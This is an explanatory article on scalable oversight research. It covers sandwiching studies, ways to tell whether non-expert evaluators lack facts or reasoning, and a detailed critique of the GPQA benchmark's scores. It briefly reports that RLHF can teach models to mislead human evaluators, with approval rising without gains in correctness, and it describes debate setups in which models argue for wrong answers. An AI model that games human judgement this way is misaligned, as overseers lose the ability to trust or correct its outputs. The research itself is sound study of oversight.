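# Non-expert and sandwiching studies: do evaluators fail for lack of facts or lack of reasoning?

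## How a sandwiching study works

A sandwiching study tests how people can supervise an AI model that is more capable than they are in some subject. People without training in that subject use the model, or train it, to do a task in it, and experts then score the result. The name comes from the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Researchers run these studies because they expect future AI systems to give answers that no human knows enough to check, and they want to learn beforehand which ways of supervising such systems work.

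The evaluator is the person who judges whether a model's answer is right, though in some experiments a weaker model does this instead. A non-expert is a participant without training in the question's field, who may be highly skilled in another. For example, a tax lawyer is a non-expert on a question about protein folding.

### Why developers depend on human judgement

Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage called pre-training, in which the model gains a broad base of information from enormous amounts of text and other data. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),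 the rewards are based on people's preferences. For mathematics and code, they can often be based on a computer's check of the output instead, such as a test run of a program the model has written.

Automatic checks can replace human judgement only where somebody can write the check, and it is hard to see what program would verify advice about a rash. Training for such tasks relies on people, as does much testing. According to the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), human error and bias constrain both, and training can amplify even slight imperfections in the feedback. RLHF therefore works only as well as people can judge the correctness or value of a model's output, which is the starting point of *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025). *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement"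 and argues that the human is fast becoming the weak link, because models' outputs are getting longer and more complex while reviewers judge them under time pressure.

If the reviewer cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, they reward whatever makes an answer seem good, and the model learns to produce more of it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language tracked the ratings at least as closely as text-based measures of qualities the raters had been surveyed about, such as factuality. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them. The ratings recorded what people liked, not whether the answers were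 correct, so the study only suggests what might mislead an evaluator.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model before and after RLHF by having people evaluate its work on question answering and programming. Training raised the evaluators' approval without a matching gain in correctness. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers as right, and on question answering they did so more often with full confidence. When the researchers trained with a more accurate reward instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning as such. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

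Researchers now use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focused on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Sandwiching studies address this second problem, where reviewers lack ability and hiring more of them helps much less than it would if they only lacked time. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight methods in production, so most of what is known about them comes from experiments.

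### Cotra's proposal

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that competing proposals for scalable oversight are hard to evaluate. Experiments on scalable oversight are circular, because a supervisor who cannot tell whether a model's answers are right also cannot tell whether a new oversight method has made them right.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this. Models at the time did not outperform all humans at open-ended tasks such as giving advice, but they seemed able to outperform some. Researchers could therefore choose a task on which a model could potentially beat one group of people but not a better-informed group of experts. The less capable group would try to get the model to perform as well as it would under the experts' supervision, and the experts could then check whether they had succeeded.

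Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Bowman and colleagues explain that such a model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but also outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts about illness, so its answer to a patient may not draw on the good material. The challenge is for non-clinicians to prompt or train the model to give only appropriate advice. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. This could fail, for instance if a popular myth turns up in the model's answer however they phrase the question. Cotra's other examples included people who cannot code supervising a coding model, and people fluent in only one of two languages supervising a translator.

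Experts take no part until the final scoring. The non-experts may not ask a clinician for help or consult the medical literature, since experts wrote it. The exercise depends on this rule because people supervising a system that outperforms every expert would have no such help, and an experiment that allowed it would test an easier problem. Taken literally, the rule also forbids web searches, which many studies of non-experts allow.

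### Roles and loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a research design with three roles. The non-expert participants understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some crucial skills or knowledge. Without help, they can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model that does it. They have to produce good results and build justified confidence that the results are good.

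The model has most or all of what the task requires but does not reliably apply it. Here, a model counts as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a modest amount of good data, makes it perform well. A capable model that still performs poorly when simply asked to do the task counts as misaligned, which does not imply hostile intent. The distinction matters because supervision can only draw out an ability that exists. If the model lacks the ability, the non-experts may fail too, and the experiment will have measured the model's limits.

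The experts have everything they need to oversee the model's work, and they try in good faith to do so. Their supervision sets an upper bound on the quality of the training signal people can provide, and they serve only as a reference for measuring everyone else.

The study has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, look at how it behaves, and try again until they are convinced that it performs satisfactorily. In the medical case, non-clinicians might revise their prompts for some weeks until they believe the advice is sound. In the outer loop, the experts review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. Because the non-experts decide when to stop, this comparison can expose misplaced confidence as well as bad advice.

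In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight strategy and run the inner loop again. The outer loop ends when they can judge whether any strategy of the kind under study is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often the strategies fail and how much harm the failures would probably do. The eventual aim is a technique that lets people complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, on many different tasks, without input from the experts. The aim is this strict because researchers who keep revising a strategy on the same task after each expert verdict will gradually fit it to those experts' opinions, which brings back some of the expertise they meant to exclude.

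Researchers can use sandwiching to test different oversight techniques. The simplest is to question the model in ordinary conversation. A more complex one is debate, in which a model argues both for and against a proposed answer and a human judge decides. Bowman and colleagues think debate suits sandwiching particularly well because a model arguing for a wrong answer has to make the best case it can, so even a normally helpful model tries to mislead the non-experts skilfully.

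In an early objection to Cotra's proposal, a commenter argued that any project that measures its success entirely by human feedback will reward what looks good to humans, even when it isn't good. Worse, the commenter argued, such projects would produce the most impressive demonstrations, because the investors and engineers who watch them are human too. The study design addresses this by having experts check the result at the end, and a model that has only learned to please non-experts should fail that check. The commenter accepted this reply, and Cotra agreed that experts, and any data from them, must stay out of the training entirely.

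They continued to disagree about how hard the problem is. The commenter thought there was an 80% chance that a solution that works across fields would require major conceptual progress, and compared the problem to drafting a contract, where a business owner working with a lawyer still usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who knows both the business and the law, despite centuries of practice. Cotra thought too little work had been done on the problem to say whether it was easy or very hard. The reply about expert checks seems right for the experiment, provided the experts are not fooled themselves. It is less reassuring about later use, when no expert can do the checking and people can rely only on the method's record on earlier tasks.

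### Chat, answer keys and guessing

Because the full design is expensive, Bowman and colleagues tested a relaxed version. Participants could talk to a fixed model but could not inspect its workings or train it further, so the goal became the best performance that person and model could reach together. These limits rule out many strategies that might have worked, which makes a failure hard to interpret. The researchers argue that a success is nearly as good as one under the full design, since developers could train the model on the answers that people and model produce together. In their experiment, people chatting with the model outscored both the model alone and unaided people.

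The researchers also replaced the experts with an answer key. Because the multiple-choice questions came from an existing test, they could score the participants without consulting an expert. But this design doesn't compare the participants with experts using the same model, and it only covers questions with one unambiguous answer, which are a small part of what people ask of AI systems.

Guessing earns marks on a multiple-choice test. Someone who guesses blindly among four options will be right 25% of the time on average, which is called the chance level. The confidence scale that Bowman's participants used started at 25% for the same reason. With two options the chance level is 50%, so a score of 50% reflects real knowledge on a four-option test but possibly none on a two-option test. A person who knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about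 40. About 95% of blind guessers will get between 17 and 33 of 100 such questions right, and percentages vary more on a shorter test. Researchers can correct a score for guessing, but no correction will show why somebody got a question wrong.

Non-experts may fail for at least two reasons, and the phrase "skills or knowledge" in their description covers both. Answering the following invented question takes both skills and knowledge. A man has red-green colour blindness, and his wife does not carry the gene variant that causes it. Their daughter has a son. What is the chance that the boy is colour-blind: 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 1?

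Answering the question requires some facts. The variant is on the X chromosome. A man has one X, which he passes to all of his daughters and none of his sons. A woman has two and passes one at random to each child. A boy is colour-blind if his single X carries the variant. Answering also requires some inference. The daughter must have her father's X, so she carries the variant. Her son receives either that X or the one from her mother, so the chance that he is colour-blind is 1/2.

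An evaluator lacks facts if they would reach the right answer once given the specific information it depends on. For example, someone who has never heard of X chromosomes might work out 1/2 as soon as a friend explains how parents pass them on. An evaluator lacks reasoning if they have the information and still don't reach the right answer. They might read all the facts above and answer 1/4 because they assume the chance halves with each generation.

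Suppose that a model gives the answer 1/4 and defends it with the same theory. An evaluator who lacks the facts cannot check the argument, and one who has the facts but cannot work out what they imply may find it persuasive. Both approve the wrong answer, and marking their verdicts against an answer key would show the same error for each. A textbook might be enough to help the first evaluator, but it would do little for the second, who needs help finding the step where the model's argument goes wrong.

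## How a study could separate missing facts from missing reasoning

A simple formula shows how much a count of right answers leaves open. Let f be the probability that an evaluator has or finds the facts a question depends on, and r the probability that they draw the right conclusion once they have those facts. They then work out the answer with probability f × r, or fr for short. Otherwise they guess, and the guess is right with probability g, the chance level. This gives:

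accuracy = fr + (1 − fr)g = g + (1 − g)fr

The formula is only an illustration, not a published law. It assumes that anyone who fails at either step guesses at random, but someone with half the facts can often rule out an option or two.

Suppose non-experts answer 40% of four-option questions correctly. Correcting for guessing gives a score of (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20, which equals fr under the formula. The non-experts might get the facts only a fifth of the time and always reason correctly from them (f = 0.2, r = 1), or they might have every fact and reason correctly a fifth of the time (f = 1, r = 0.2). Both f and r could also be about 0.45. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to identify the cause. Testing more people would make the estimate of 0.20 more precise but would not separate f from r.

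Psychologists use related models to analyse test scores. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* describes a family of models that explain people's answers by hidden mental steps that each succeed or fail, with guessing as the fallback. Ramírez, Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Complexity of Analogical Reasoning*, used an equation of the same form for a picture-puzzle test. It multiplies the probabilities of mastering each component a puzzle requires, so strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. They could estimate the components separately because different puzzles required different ones.

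Without such variation, there are too few equations, since the 40% score gives only one equation for two unknowns. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) shows a similar problem in another model from test theory, where infinitely many sets of values satisfy four constraints on five unknowns. Researchers can get more equations by deliberately changing f and r.

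### Available facts and possessed facts

Letting people search the web, as many studies of non-experts do, can raise f, but only if the evaluator knows what to search for, recognises the relevant page and understands it. If evaluators manage each step 60% of the time, they manage all three only about 22% of the time.

Lange-Drenth, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Patients With Cancer Searching for Cancer- or Health-Specific Web-Based Information*, watched 21 patients search the web while thinking aloud. One task described exhaustion that sleep does not relieve and asked for the name of the symptom (fatigue). Six of the 19 who tried it failed. Across all tasks, 19 of the 21 used search terms that were too general or off-topic. Experts have an advantage here because they know the vocabulary. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) summarises earlier research in which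 psychology experts found more correct answers than novices, mainly because they kept rewording their searches with terms from the field.

The patients also did little to judge the pages they found. About 85% of the pages they opened were among Google's first five results, and 20 of the 21 patients did not check a page's source or date. They failed 40% of the tasks. Most of them normally spent less than an hour a day online, so the participants in a typical AI study may well search better.

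People can also reach a good page and still get the answer wrong. Chevalier and Dosso (2025), in *The Influence of Medical Expertise and Information Search Skills*, compared ten medical students and residents with ten computer science students, who rated their own search skills higher. Both groups searched the open web without a time limit. Nine of the ten medical participants diagnosed a patient correctly, and none of the computer scientists did. On a treatment question, the average scores were 0.85 and 0.1 out of 1. (The 0.85 is odd, since ten people marked simply right or wrong cannot average it, but the gap is very large.)

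The treatment question was whether to give an anticoagulant to an 83-year-old woman with a past stroke, an irregular heartbeat and three recent falls. A Swiss medical journal was among the main sites for both the medical participants and the computer scientists, and the credibility of the two groups' sources did not differ significantly. Worse sources are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The computer scientists may not have understood what they read, or they may have understood it but misjudged the risk of another stroke against the risk of bleeding after a fall. The medical participants also had prior knowledge, and everyone had to write their answer from memory after closing the browser. The results do not show which of these factors mattered most.

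Web access makes a fact available, but an evaluator possesses it only after finding, recognising and understanding it. Since f measures possession, researchers cannot set it to 1 just because participants had a browser. An evaluator who fails with web access may still lack the fact, so the failure does not prove missing reasoning.

An experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how easy it would be to make this mistake. Participants judged whether claims were true or false, and some were shown ten paragraphs from Wikipedia with each claim. Those participants were right 73% of the time, a chance-corrected score of 0.46. The paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. Taking 0.815 as f would give an r of about 0.56, which would suggest poor reasoning. But the 81.5% only measures how often the evidence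 was on the screen, and participants could easily have missed or misread a sentence in ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each.

The same gap appears when the facts come from a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), members of the public used one of three chatbots to work out what might be wrong with a patient. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, yet participants listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Only about a third of the conditions the chatbots suggested were relevant, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones. The models, which included GPT-4o, were much weaker than today's, and a stronger model might suggest fewer irrelevant conditions.

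### Crossing facts with reasoning

A better experiment would give people the facts and the reasoning separately. For each question, researchers would write a sheet of the facts the answer depends on and a worked chain of reasoning that sets out the inferences in order. They would then use a 2×2 design, randomly assigning participants to receive neither aid, only the fact sheet, only the chain of reasoning, or both.

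For the colour-blindness question, the sheet would explain how parents pass on X chromosomes and when a boy is colour-blind. The chain would have participants work out which X the daughter must have from her father, then the chance that she passes it to her son, then whether one copy is enough to make him colour-blind. It has to leave out the facts on the sheet, or it would supply both the facts and the reasoning. It also has to leave out the answer, or participants could copy it.

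If the aids work perfectly, the sheet raises f to 1 and the chain raises r to 1. The three explanations of the 40% score then predict different results:

| Cause of the 40% score | Neither aid | Facts only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts (f = 0.2, r = 1) | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Missing reasoning (f = 1, r = 0.2) | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Some of each (f and r about 0.45) | 40% | 59% | 59% | 100% |

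If only the sheet helps, people lacked facts, and if only the chain helps, they lacked reasoning. If they lacked some of both, either aid alone adds about 19 points but the two together add 60, because facts help little without the reasoning to use them. When f and r are both close to zero, neither aid helps without the other, so researchers who tried only the sheet would wrongly conclude that facts were not the problem. If people still do badly with both aids, they may not have read or understood the aids, or the answer key may be wrong.

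Real aids will not work perfectly, but the formula can still be checked. Suppose the sheet raises f by the same factor with or without the chain, and the chain raises r by the same factor with or without the sheet. Then the chance-corrected score with neither aid, multiplied by the score with both, should equal the product of the two single-aid scores. In the last row of the table, 0.20 × 1 is about 0.45 × 0.45. A clear departure from this equality would mean that the formula is too simple for the people or questions in the study. The check needs a lot of data. With 100 independent answers per condition, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 40% from 59% but too large to compare the products precisely.

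Participants without an aid should also get a handout, since any handout may make people try harder. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control with AI models, comparing relevant information with information from unrelated problems. A human study could use a sheet of irrelevant facts as long as the aid.

Si and colleagues tested a fairly similar design with 80 people. Accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 74% with an explanation written by ChatGPT. Showing both did not significantly improve accuracy over the paragraphs alone. However, the explanations contained facts as well as reasoning and ended in a verdict, which was wrong for 22% of the claims, so the table above can't be used to interpret these results.

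Experiments on AI oversight often vary only the facts available to the judge. In some of the tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the models arguing for an answer can read an article that the judge cannot see, while other tasks have no such gap. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, appears in both forms. When a judge improves on a task with a hidden article, the arguments may just have passed on some of its contents, so the improvement tells us little about whether they would help a judge who had the article but could not follow it. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue more generally that oversight methods differ in how much information or intelligence they give the judge, and that it is not obvious how to adjust for this when comparing them.

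### Where the two factors run together

Choosing the right facts for the sheet takes expertise. A genetics textbook contains everything needed to answer the colour-blindness question, along with thousands of irrelevant facts. If the sheet lists only the relevant ones, the reader can tell from them what kind of problem it is and roughly where to look for the solution. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, acknowledge this difficulty in experiments that give AI models facts. The key facts may make a problem easier by narrowing the search for a solution, even if the model had already learned them.

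A gain from the sheet can therefore overstate how many facts people lacked. Researchers could quiz participants on the individual facts beforehand. If someone knows every fact and still improves with the sheet, they lacked a sense of which facts mattered. Researchers could also give some participants a longer sheet that mixes the relevant facts with true but useless ones. If they do much worse than people with the short sheet, part of the short sheet's benefit came from having the relevant facts picked out.

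Giving participants the chain, like giving them the web, doesn't ensure that they can use it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read reasoning written by AI models and answered multiple-choice questions about which steps depended on which. They were right only 29% of the time, and a background in science or technology made no difference. A chain that an expert writes for beginners should be easier to follow than a model's reasoning, but a participant who fails with it may still not have understood it.

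Participants may also pick the right option from hints in the chain without understanding it. A follow-up question about a different family would help detect this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test, in which people were asked about a related claim after reading a debate between two AI models. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers say the benefit carried over, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

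The formula also treats f and r as independent, and they may not be. Suppose half the participants have f and r of 0.9, and the other half have 0.1 for both. Both averages are 0.5, so the formula gives a chance-corrected score of 0.25 and an accuracy of 44% on four-option questions. The true figures are 0.41 and 56%, because the people who have the facts are also the ones who can use them. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in AI models. Smaller models more often lacked the information they needed and made less use of it when they received it.

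Facts can also improve a person's reasoning directly. Medical researchers have long argued about whether doctors' diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, and one review of 100 errors attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 62 hospital doctors. The doctors first saw cases of certain diseases and then diagnosed new patients who resembled those cases but had something else. Across four such patients, doctors who knew less about telling look-alike diseases apart wrongly diagnosed the earlier disease 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 for those who knew more, and both groups took about the same time.

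A reviewer might have blamed those errors on a reasoning bias, although more knowledge would perhaps have prevented many of them. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so some other difference between the doctors could explain part of the result. But the result suggests that a fact sheet might raise r as well as f, in which case the whole gain would count as an effect of missing facts in the 2×2 experiment.

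### False beliefs and misplaced trust

The formula's lowest possible accuracy is chance, when f or r is zero, but people who believe something false can score below that. Carro and colleagues designed their experiment so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to reject a true claim about how the United States restricted them. One group began at 41.3% on two-option questions, which would make fr about −0.17, an impossible value for a probability. Chance may have played a part, since other groups began between 46% and 51%. Those scores could come from guessing, or equally from true and false beliefs cancelling out.

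When a model is involved, evaluators can also fail because they trust it too much. Let d be the probability of deference, meaning that the evaluator adopts the model's answer without an independent reason to think it right, and let m be the model's own accuracy. If deference is equally likely on every question, then:

accuracy = dm + (1 − d)[g + (1 − g)fr]

If the non-experts who score 40% alone defer 60% of the time to a model that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises to 70%. Under the original formula, fr would appear to triple from 0.20 to 0.60, although their knowledge and reasoning have not changed. On the questions the model gets wrong, their accuracy is 16%, below the 25% they would get by guessing.

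If d is 1, the evaluator gets the same score as the model. Sudhir and colleagues use this case to argue against ranking oversight methods by the judge's accuracy. Because today's models are mostly truthful, a judge who believed everything they said would outscore judges using more careful methods, while providing no oversight.

Trust can also lower f. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 non-experts assessed an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open the source documents with one click. Participants used the documents less when the system also gave a written explanation, and those who trusted the system more tended to rely more on its explanations. Evaluators may not read facts they would have looked up if working alone, because the model seems to have dealt with the question.

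To measure deference, researchers would need to show some participants the model's answers, including wrong ones, and compare accuracy on the same questions with and without the model. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people were right about 49% of the time without help on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, but only 35% of the time when they saw its explanation. Adding the fact sheet would help show why people defer. If people who have the sheet reject the wrong answer, they had probably deferred because they lacked the facts to check it. If they pass a quiz on the facts and still accept the wrong answer, they may have been unable to reason from those facts to the right one, or they may not have tried. Their accuracy on the same questions with the sheet but without the model would help distinguish these explanations.

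## Google-proof question sets

The 40% score for non-experts in the previous section is invented, but many real figures of this kind come from GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, which David Rein and seven colleagues released in 2023. It has difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A question is Google-proof if skilled non-experts mostly fail it even with time and unrestricted web search. Such questions suit sandwiching studies because experts can settle answers that non-experts can't. Samuel Bowman, one of Rein's co-authors, had led the experiment with chatting participants a year earlier.

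### Writing and validating the questions

According to a web summary of their paper *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues hired 61 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork. All had a PhD in their field or were working towards one. An expert in one field, say a chemist, wrote a question and its answer. Two other chemists then tried it, to check that the question had a clear answer and that the writer had got it right. Finally, people from other fields tried it. A contractor could therefore be an expert on one question and a non-expert on another.

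The non-experts could use the web freely, but not large language models. They had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question, and took 37 minutes on average, with a median of 30. The researchers described them as "highly skilled and incentivized", in a passage quoted by the newsletter From the New World. All this made the set expensive. Greg Burnham, head of benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, says in an Epoch AI podcast that the effort was worth it because GPQA kept separating stronger models from weaker ones for about two years.

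The contractors produced 546 valid questions, which make up the extended set. The main set contains 448 of these and the Diamond set 198. Another web summary, aicatnews' *GPQA*, describes the selection rules for a question with two expert and three non-expert validators. A question entered the main set if at least one expert agreed with its answer and at least one non-expert got it wrong. It entered the Diamond set if both experts agreed with its answer and at least two non-experts got it wrong.

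Experts scored 81.3% on Diamond, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), so the set can't consist only of questions that both experts answered correctly. Later papers often describe it that way, including *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents. An expert who answered wrongly but then accepted the question writer's answer must sometimes have counted as agreeing.

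### The headline scores

On GPQA's extended set, experts answered 65% of the questions in their own field correctly and non-experts answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing. These are the best-known GPQA figures, and they are often attributed to the wrong question set. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks model scores, gives the 65% and 34% figures as scores on Diamond.

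The non-experts scored 34% and the experts 65%, where random guessing would score 25%. If everyone who was stuck guessed at random, the non-experts worked out about 12% of the answers, (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75, and the experts about 53%, (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75. With three non-experts per question, the 34% is based on roughly 1,600 answers, so it is very unlikely to be above 25% by luck.

The corrected score of 0.12 is less certain than the 34%, because people who are stuck may not guess at random. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes GPQA's wrong options as designed to attract non-experts. If these options led stuck non-experts to pick the right answer only 15% of the time, the corrected score would be 0.22. If non-experts could always rule out one wrong option and guessed among the other three, they would guess right a third of the time, and the corrected score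 would be only 0.01.

The average non-expert score hides large differences between groups. *Search-o1* (2025), a paper about giving AI models a search tool, reproduces the human scores by field. Biologists scored 28.8% on chemistry, which is close to guessing, while chemists scored 45.6% on biology, or 0.27 after correcting for guessing. Non-experts vary in how much they know about a field, so a chemist judging a biology question may be a poor stand-in for a member of the public.

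The experts also made many mistakes, often slips on very hard questions rather than disagreements about the answer. When Rein and colleagues discounted the mistakes that experts recognised afterwards, expert accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. Their count was conservative, so the other 26% probably includes more slips, but it may also include questions whose listed answer is wrong or disputed. A non-expert who reasons perfectly is marked wrong when the listed answer is wrong. The extended set therefore has some unreliable answers, which is a good reason to prefer Diamond for testing models, though Diamond has a different problem when used to measure people.

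### What the Diamond filter does to the scores

Non-experts scored about 22% on Diamond, which is worse than guessing. The researchers picked the Diamond questions partly because these same non-experts had got them wrong, and this alone would lower the score. The result therefore doesn't show that hard questions or tempting wrong options make people with web access do worse than guessing.

The non-expert part of the Diamond rule keeps only questions that at most one of three non-experts got right. This selection alone lowers the non-expert score. Suppose all the questions are equally hard, and each non-expert independently has a 34% chance of getting any question right. The chance that all three get it wrong is 0.66³, or about 0.29. The chance that exactly one gets it right is 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or about 0.44. About 73% of the questions then pass, and the average score on them is 0.44 / (3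 × 0.73), or about 20%, compared with 34% on all the questions.

All the questions in this example are equally hard, so the filter cuts the score from 34% to 20% only by selecting questions on which the non-experts were unlucky. A new group of non-experts would score 34% on the same questions. If the three non-experts had guessed at random, the filter would have cut their score from 25% to about 17%. The real questions surely differ in difficulty, and Diamond probably is harder for non-experts than the rest of the set. But the filter alone could produce a score as low as 22%, so the non-experts' 22% on Diamond is no evidence that they do worse than chance.

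The Diamond rule also biases the experts' score, but upward, because it favours questions on which they did well. OpenAI later provided a partial check by recruiting its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, according to *ReasonCACHE* (2026), compared with 81.3% for the original validators. OpenAI's experts may have been less able or less motivated, but we would expect a drop like this if selection had inflated the original score.

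| Who answered | Set | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Extended | 65% | 0.53 |
| Experts, discounting recognised mistakes | Extended | 74% | 0.65 |
| Non-experts with the web | Extended | 34% | 0.12 |
| Original experts | Diamond | 81.3% | 0.75 |
| OpenAI's experts | Diamond | 69.7% | 0.60 |
| Original non-experts with the web | Diamond | about 22% | −0.04 |

The gap between experts and non-experts is 31 points on the extended set and 59 on Diamond. The way Diamond's questions were selected widens its gap by raising experts' scores and lowering non-experts' scores. The extended set, or Diamond given to new people from both groups, would provide a better estimate of the real difference.

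### Does web access barely help?

GPQA does not measure how much web search helps non-experts on hard questions, although people often cite it as evidence that search helps little. Its non-experts took more than half an hour per question and scored 34%, only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. All of them had the web, so there is no group without it to compare them with. Such a group might have scored 25%, which would mean that search added all nine points, or 34%, which would mean that it added nothing. The group might even have scored below 25%, if the wrong options misled people, and then search would have added more than nine points.

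On Diamond, the selection rule makes the claim close to circular. If a question's answer appears on the first page of search results, two or three non-experts will probably get it right, and the rule excludes it. The remaining questions are ones that non-experts with web access have already tended to get wrong, so they are a poor test of whether web access helps. The extended set is less open to this objection, but its writers also tried to make the questions hard to answer by searching. GPQA therefore shows that experts can write many questions that half an hour of searching won't answer, but not how common such questions are among those people ask in practice.

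*Search-o1* includes the missing comparison between scores with and without web access, though for a model rather than people. QwQ-32B-Preview, a fairly small reasoning model from 2024, scored 58.1% on Diamond without the web. Adding ten web documents to each question raised this to only 58.6%. When the model could choose what to search for, and condensed the pages before using them, it scored 63.6%. The larger gain amounts to 11 questions out of 198, and some of it may be chance. The difference between the two web results fits the earlier point that having web access is not the same as having the facts. But a model learns a lot of science during training, so it has less to gain from the web than a physicist answering a chemistry question.

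Whether a question is Google-proof also depends on the tools people have. The 2023 participants could not use a chatbot. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so a non-expert could beat the experts by deferring to it.

### Obscure knowledge or hard reasoning?

Many researchers treat GPQA as a test of reasoning, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) uses it to represent all such tests. The newsletter *From the New World* disagrees. GPQA's validation procedure keeps the questions that generalists can't solve, so the newsletter concludes that GPQA by definition tests very narrow domain expertise.

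The scores by field are the best support for this view. Chemists scored 72.6% on chemistry and 34.5% on physics, and physicists scored 57.9% on physics and 31.6% on chemistry. Each comparison uses the same group of people, so differences in intelligence or general reasoning ability can't explain the gaps. If GPQA mainly tested general reasoning, a chemist who reasons well should also do fairly well on physics.

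The argument shows that non-experts lack something specific to the field, but what they lack may not be facts. Chemists also learn how to reason about chemistry, such as how to break a reaction into stages and which stage to check first. A physicist who had every relevant fact might still not know how to begin. The selection rule records only that non-experts failed, not whether they lacked facts or ways of reasoning.

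Some evidence from models also supports the knowledge view. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to work in steps before it answers, does not consistently improve scores on GPQA. If reasoning were the main obstacle, one might expect working in steps to help. This evidence is weak, though, because a prompt only asks a model to reason and doesn't make it better at reasoning.

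Training a model to reason had a much larger effect. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 77.3% on Diamond, compared with 50.6% for the earlier GPT-4o. Corrected for guessing, the scores were 0.70 and 0.34. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer over 64 attempts raised its score only to 56.1%, so its errors were not just occasional slips. The two models may have differed in other ways, but OpenAI designed this training to improve reasoning, and it seems unlikely to have also taught o1 enough obscure science to explain the whole gain. This is probably the strongest argument that GPQA tests reasoning.

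Balachandran and colleagues asked GPT-4o each Diamond question five times and counted the question as solved if any of the five answers was right. Five independent blind guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning models, which scored between 76% and 78% on a single attempt, so its result is no sign that it had the necessary facts. The result is also weak support for their conclusion that even an ordinary model is very likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's. Their comparison of subjects is more useful, and suggests that reasoning matters most in physics, while chemistry and biology may depend more on knowledge.

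The experts' own mistakes also point towards failures of reasoning. An expert who gets a question wrong and then recognises the mistake usually had the relevant background, or the explanation would not have convinced them so easily. Some may have forgotten a fact, but others presumably lost track of a calculation or overlooked a case. *From the New World* published an article arguing that GPQA doesn't test reasoning, and a reader with a PhD in organic chemistry commented that most chemists with that degree would miss the answer to one chemistry question unless they wrote out every possibility. That question requires careful work rather than knowledge of a rare fact.

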